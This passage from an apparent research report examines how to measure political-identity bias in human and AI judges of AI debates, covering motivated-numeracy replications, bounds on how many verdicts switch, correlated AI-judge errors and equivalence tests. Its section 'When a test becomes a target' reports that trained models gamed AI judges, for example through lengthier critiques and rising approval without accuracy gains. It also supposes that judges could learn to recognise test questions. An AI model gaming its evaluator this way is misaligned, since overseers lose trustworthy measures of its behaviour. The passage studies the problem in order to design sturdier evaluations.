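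Requiring agreement made minority judges conform more. In uniform panels of three, 53.8% of them changed their answer when the panel had to reach a consensus, compared with 25.1% when they were free to disagree. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the consensus discussions. These results support two features of deliberative polls, mixed groups and private final answers, although the AI judges discussed science and technology, not politics.

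### Whether skilled reasoners are more partisan

A deliberative verdict is a good standard only if reflection weakens the influence of political identity. A well-known experiment suggests that it might do the opposite. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave people a table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some, the table was about whether cities that banned concealed handguns had less crime:

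| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the cities without one, so the cities with a ban did worse. At first glance the ban seems to work, because the 75% amounts to 223 cities. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the correct answer favoured the ban. Others saw a table about whether a skin cream cured a rash.

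People with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream problem, and their politics made no difference. On the handgun problem, liberal Democrats tended to be right when the numbers supported the ban, and conservative Republicans tended to be right when the numbers did not support it. This political gap was larger among people with better numerical skills.

One possible explanation is that skilled people calculate selectively. Someone who dislikes the obvious answer has a reason to check it and may find that it is wrong, while someone who likes it can accept it without checking. Less skilled people may miss the correct answer either way. If debate judges also check selectively, choosing more able judges or giving them more time could widen the gap between the parties.

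### Failed and mixed replications

Later experiments have usually found the political bias, but they have much less often found that it is stronger among skilled people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave 746 mostly British participants the skin cream problem or a similar one about immigration policy. The bias appeared, but it was not clearly stronger among the more numerate. All participants had first spent about ten minutes researching their topic online, so brief research does not remove the bias. Because nobody skipped this step, the experiment can't show whether the research reduced the bias.

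Researchers count the replications differently. Connor and colleagues listed four successes, one of them by two of the original researchers. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. They put Persson, Andersson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) among the mixed results, though others describe it as a failure. In *Key Insight* (2017), a post on its website, Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project asks whether one of the failed attempts was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that some failures came from small samples that did not represent typical Americans.

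Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to address that objection. They gave problems with the original numbers to 2,355 people from a nationally representative US panel, about twice the original sample. Each person got one of five topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited them, and the political bias was the same size at every level of numeracy.

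On gun control alone, the estimates were in the opposite direction to the original result. An answer that suited people's politics raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate and by 2 points among the more numerate. That difference could be due to chance, but it weakens the argument that the original effect is specific to guns.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had suggested that the original result might reflect prior beliefs, because skilled people might rely more on what they already thought about gun control than on their identity. Stagnaro and colleagues also tested this and found that people were about 6 points more accurate when the answer matched their prior belief, but skilled people did not rely on their beliefs any more than others did. After accounting for those beliefs, people were still about 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics. Some of that difference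 may come from beliefs the survey measured poorly, but it is reasonable evidence of an identity effect.

Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. In *Bayesian or biased?*, more analytical thinkers updated their political beliefs more like an unbiased Bayesian would. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people treated two invented climate studies more equally, but could not determine whether numeracy changes how much existing attitudes influence people.

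The claim that better reasoners are more partisan now looks doubtful. It is better supported that skill makes people more accurate without removing their bias. But skill is different from reflection, since a judge with strong numerical skills may still reflect very little before giving a verdict.

### Making the evidence easier to understand

We learn more about reflection from experiments that change the task than from comparisons between people. In Tappin and McKay's experiments, described earlier, information weakened the influence of party cues, but extra mental effort did not. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found something similar with numerical tables. Participants judged whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism, or whether a skin cream had worked. Everyone solved the same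 problem twice, with help the second time.

In the first experiment, explaining how to do the calculation to 974 people in the UK reduced the bias on the prayer room problem only slightly. In the second, adding the percentages to the table reduced the bias substantially. Participants in both experiments had a second attempt, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the larger improvement. The researchers sorted people by their attitudes to authority and tradition, so the bias may reflect beliefs about Muslims as much as loyalty to a party.

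Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which simpler numbers made people more accurate but hardly reduced the bias. Participants still had to work out the proportions themselves, so the difficulty of the arithmetic may matter less than whether someone has already done it for them.

A debater can calculate the percentages for a judge. An AI system opposing the ordinance could point out that crime fell in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of cities without one, which would leave the judge little to misread. Its opponent might mention only that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban. Researchers could give some judges the raw table, some the percentages, and some a debate in which one system cites the 223 cities and the other responds with the percentages. If that response reduces the gap between judges from different political parties as much as the percentages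 alone do, a quick debate could provide some of the benefit of longer deliberation.

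## What the tests cannot show, alone or together

Researchers can fix many of the problems described so far with more judges, better-matched transcripts or an extra version of a question. Other limits would remain even with unlimited judges. One is that each person judges only one version of a debate, so researchers never learn what they would have decided in the other.

### From averages to individual judges

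Suppose 60% of judges choose a side in one version of a mirrored question and 48% choose it in the other. It is tempting to conclude that the swap changed 12% of the verdicts, but the true share could be far higher. Let *b* be the percentage of judges who would choose the side only in the first version, and *c* the percentage who would choose it only in the second. Judges who would choose it in both versions add equally to the 60% and the 48%, so:

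b − c = 60 − 48 = 12

share whose verdict depends on the version = b + c = 12 + 2c

The smallest possible value of *c* is 0, which gives 12%. The largest is 40, because judges who choose the side only in the second version must come from the 40% who don't choose it in the first. That gives 12 + 80 = 92%. Both extremes fit the results perfectly:

| Judges who would choose the side | Fewest affected | Most affected |
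|---|---|---|
| In both versions | 48% | 8% |
| Only in the first | 12% | 52% |
| Only in the second | 0% | 40% |
| In neither | 40% | 0% |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives limits of this kind for each direction of switching and proves that they are as tight as the data allow. If half of a website's users click on a button whether they see the old design or the new one, the redesign may have affected nobody, everybody or any share in between. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that random assignment doesn't narrow this range, because it provides no information about how one person's responses to the two versions are related.

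The extremes are unlikely. The share would reach 92% only if every judge who rejected the side in one version accepted it in the other, and some would surely find its arguments weak in both. The share is exactly 12% if no judge switches in the unexpected direction, but a Democrat anxious to seem fair might be harder on Democrats. If 5% of judges overcorrect like this, the share is 22%.

Researchers can narrow the range by dividing judges into groups. In the parking lot example, 55% of all judges found a violation when the office was Republican and 52.5% did when it was Democratic, so between 2.5% and 92.5% of verdicts could have depended on the party. Calculating these limits separately for Democratic and Republican judges, then averaging them, gives 12.5% to 82.5%. The double-standard score of 12.5 is therefore a minimum for the percentage of verdicts that depended on identity. This problem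 mostly affects human judges, since researchers can show an AI model both versions of the case.

### A bias that every judge shares

Comparing judges with each other can't reveal a bias they all have. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a government broke a trade agreement by subsidising its steelmakers, and every judge is American. In one version the government is the United States, and in the other it is Canada. In this invented result, the following shares find that it broke the agreement:

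| Judges | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 60% |
| Republicans | 42% | 62% |

The parties nearly agree in each version, and their double-standard score is zero, yet both are 20 points harsher on Canada. The score cancels any difference that affects all judges equally, whether it comes from poorly matched versions or from a national bias, which may be the cause here.

Adding Canadian judges would help. If they were 20 points harsher on the United States, the versions would probably be well matched and the judges from both nations biased. But researchers would first have to think of nationality as a possible source of bias. If all the judges own houses and the debate is about allowing apartment buildings nearby, swapping political parties will not reveal a bias that comes from owning a house. A deliberative panel of homeowners could have the same bias.

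Panels of AI judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The earlier adjustment for several verdicts from one person shows how much this matters:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel was not meaningfully better than its best member, and that unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that combining models from different families is not enough to make their errors independent when they all receive the same prompt.

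These researchers could measure shared errors because they had the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. For the ordinance, developers could do this only for the factual parts of the debate, such as whether a debater reported a study's figures correctly. That check would not reveal a bias that all the judges share about how to weigh safety against freedom.

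### What a null result would have to show

A null result, meaning one with no statistically significant effect, is also hard to interpret. If researchers find no double standard in the parking lot debate, they may have had too few judges, the judges may have overlooked the volunteer's party, or opposite biases may have cancelled out. For example, if half of the Democratic judges are 10 points more lenient toward Democratic volunteers and the other half are 10 points harsher, Democrats as a group will appear unbiased.

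Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly always because a result was not significant. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can use an equivalence test to rule out effects large enough to matter. Before collecting data they choose a bound, such as 5 points. They then test whether they can reject a true score of 5 or more, and whether they can reject a score of −5 or less. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. With that bound, there are four possible outcomes:

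| Double-standard score | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 4 | No detectable bias, and any bias is small |
| 1 | −7 to 9 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | A real but small bias |
| 8 | 4 to 12 | A real bias that may be large |

The court judges in Kahan and colleagues' experiment had an average score of −5, with a 90% interval from about −15 to 5. This interval rules out favouritism toward their own side of much more than 5 points, but it is too wide to show that their bias was within 5 points in either direction, or even within 10.

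Adapting the formula in Lakens to a double-standard score gives the number of judges needed in each of the four cells. If the true score is zero and verdicts split about evenly, an 80% chance of establishing a bound of 5 points takes:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 860

That is about 3,400 judges in total. A bound of 2 points would take about 21,000.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a bound use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This would be a poor rule for debate, because a team with few judges could then call a 15-point bias negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, advise considering the consequences of acting on the result. For debate, these include the accumulated effect of a small bias in training. Researchers could also compare the bias with the effect of evidence. If a strong study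 moves verdicts by 12 points more than a weak one, they might require that identity move verdicts by less than 3 points.

Little and Nunnari obtained an unusually informative null result with the order test described earlier. In their first study, 1,500 people in the United States evaluated six real ballot propositions. Support was about 12 points higher when people saw endorsements from their own party rather than the other party. Biased reading would have made this effect larger when the endorsements came first, but the estimated difference was −0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound was about 1 point.

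Their second study makes this more convincing because it shows that the method can detect an order effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people assigned to argue in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than people assigned to argue against. Learning their side beforehand added almost 5 points to this difference.

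The null result doesn't rule out an effect of political identity. The propositions had supporters in both parties, so people may have had less to defend than they would in a debate about handguns. Someone who simply follows a party would also do so whether its endorsement came first or last. The study is good evidence that endorsements did not bias how people read the arguments, but it doesn't show why the endorsements were so influential.

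To claim that identity has little effect on debate verdicts, researchers would need narrow intervals for each party, and for strong and weak partisans separately. They would also need many debates, evidence that judges noticed the political details, and evidence that the same method can detect a known effect. Even then, the claim would apply only to averages, because two versions could each win 50% of verdicts whether no judge or every judge switched between them.

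### Right for a political reason, wrong without one

A judge can be unaffected by political identity and still be unreliable. For example, a judge who always sides with the first speaker would show no double standard on any mirrored question.

An identity-driven verdict can also be correct. Suppose an AI debate is about the table of invented crime figures from the numeracy experiment, which at first glance suggests that handgun bans work. A Republican judge dislikes that conclusion and therefore checks the proportions, finds that the cities with a ban did worse, and correctly rejects the conclusion. If the same numbers had seemed to support a Republican policy, the judge would have accepted them at first glance and been wrong.

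*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a wrong verdict in which political identity played no part. An AI judge accepted a solution to a school arithmetic problem about how many pictures three children had drawn. The solution was clear and every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Making judges less sensitive to identity could therefore make some verdicts worse. If the Republican judge stopped checking unwelcome results, the double standard would disappear, but the judge would be wrong about both policies. If the judge started checking welcome results too, the double standard would disappear and accuracy would improve.

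### When a test becomes a target

Developers who can measure identity effects will want to reduce them, either by choosing the AI judges and debaters that score best or by rewarding good scores in training. Both methods can make the score less informative.

If developers choose the AI judge with the lowest measured double-standard score, luck alone can make a biased judge look unbiased. Suppose 20 judges all have a true score of 5, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest measured score will be about −0.6 on average, so the chosen judge will probably look unbiased although it is no better than the others. Developers should test it again on new questions before relying on it.

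Training is a larger problem, because a system can learn to exploit errors in whatever measures its performance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained on mathematics to win an AI judge's approval won more of it as its answers became less accurate. Adding an opposing critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think systems trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

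Wang trained small models against several AI judges and found the same gap between approval and accuracy. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy on new problems did not improve. Within a family of models, larger judges were harder to fool.

Both experiments used mathematics, so the researchers could see accuracy stall or fall. Debates about the ordinance have no answer key, so researchers could not see this there. If developers penalise identity appeals and coders then count fewer of them, debaters may have stopped making them or may have learned to make appeals that the coders miss. An AI judge rewarded for consistency on mirrored questions might learn to recognise such questions and still favour one party on others.

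Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of both training and selection, preferably tests that differ in kind from those they train on. For example, they might train on mirrored questions and then check whether removing political cues still changes verdicts. If only the scores on mirrored questions improve, training has probably only taught the judge to pass that test.

### What each explanation predicts

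The table lists the results researchers should see if only one explanation for a partisan split is true and judges otherwise treat evidence fairly. For the persona swap, it lists what a debater that expected that explanation to hold would probably add.

| Test | Political identity | Prior belief | Values | Trust in sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a weak study with a strong one | Beliefs move less in the party it displeases | Same change in log odds for both parties | Same change in log odds for both parties | Beliefs move less in the party that distrusts the source |
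| Mirrored question with an incidental party | Verdicts favour the judge's party | No change | No change | No change |
| Remove slogans | Gap narrows | No change | No change | No change |
| Remove source labels | Gap narrows | No change | No change | Gap narrows |
| Show party positions before the arguments, not after | Larger effect, if loyalty biases reading | No change | No change | No change |
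| Persona swap | Appeals to the group | Replies to likely objections | Appeals to values | Sources the judge trusts |
| Judges' stated reasons | Mostly about arguments | About arguments | About values | About sources |
| Judge again after a month | Brief reactions fade, but loyalty lasts | Return toward the prior belief | Little change | Change if judges forget the source |
| Extended deliberation | Gap may narrow | Gap narrows as people share information | Gap remains | Gap narrows if both parties accept the experts |
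| Can any combination separate it from identity? | – | No, if loyalty formed the belief | No, if loyalty formed the values | No, if loyalty formed the trust |

The last row marks three pairs that these tests can't separate when loyalty shaped people's beliefs before the experiment. Suppose one Republican doubts handgun bans after reading widely, and another came to doubt them just as strongly because other Republicans do. If both now treat new evidence fairly, they will respond identically to any debate. Little and Nunnari call a motive that affects only prior beliefs nearly impossible to detect with any design. They consider it less harmful in the long run, because people who treat evidence fairly should agree once they see enough of it, but a single debate may not provide nearly enough.

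The tests also cannot show whether a judge's values and trust come from reflection or political identity. One judge may trust a progressive think tank because of its record, while another sincerely believes it is reliable because progressives say so. Removing the think tank's name would affect both judges in the same way.

Combining three tests rules out the most alternative explanations: mirrored questions, removing cues in stages, and varying the strength of evidence while measuring beliefs before and after. Because the tests have different weaknesses, using them together helps answer the objection by Tappin and colleagues that a treatment often changes more than political motivation. For example, trust in a think tank could explain why its label affects verdicts, but not why judges are harsher on a volunteer in a parking lot when the volunteer belongs to the other party. Mirrored questions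 can't be used on the ordinance itself, but the other two tests can. Researchers who can run only two tests should drop the one that varies evidence strength, since it needs thousands of verdicts and can't separate identity from trust.

Suppose the double-standard score on the parking lot cases is 12, removing slogans narrows the gap over the ordinance by 10 points, and judges in both parties respond equally to the strong study. Differences in prior beliefs, values or trust would not easily explain the first two results. The third would suggest that loyalty shifts verdicts without making judges discount the evidence. If instead removing slogans had changed nothing and removing the think tank's name had narrowed the gap, trust would plausibly explain that part of the split, and only the parking lot cases would clearly point to identity.
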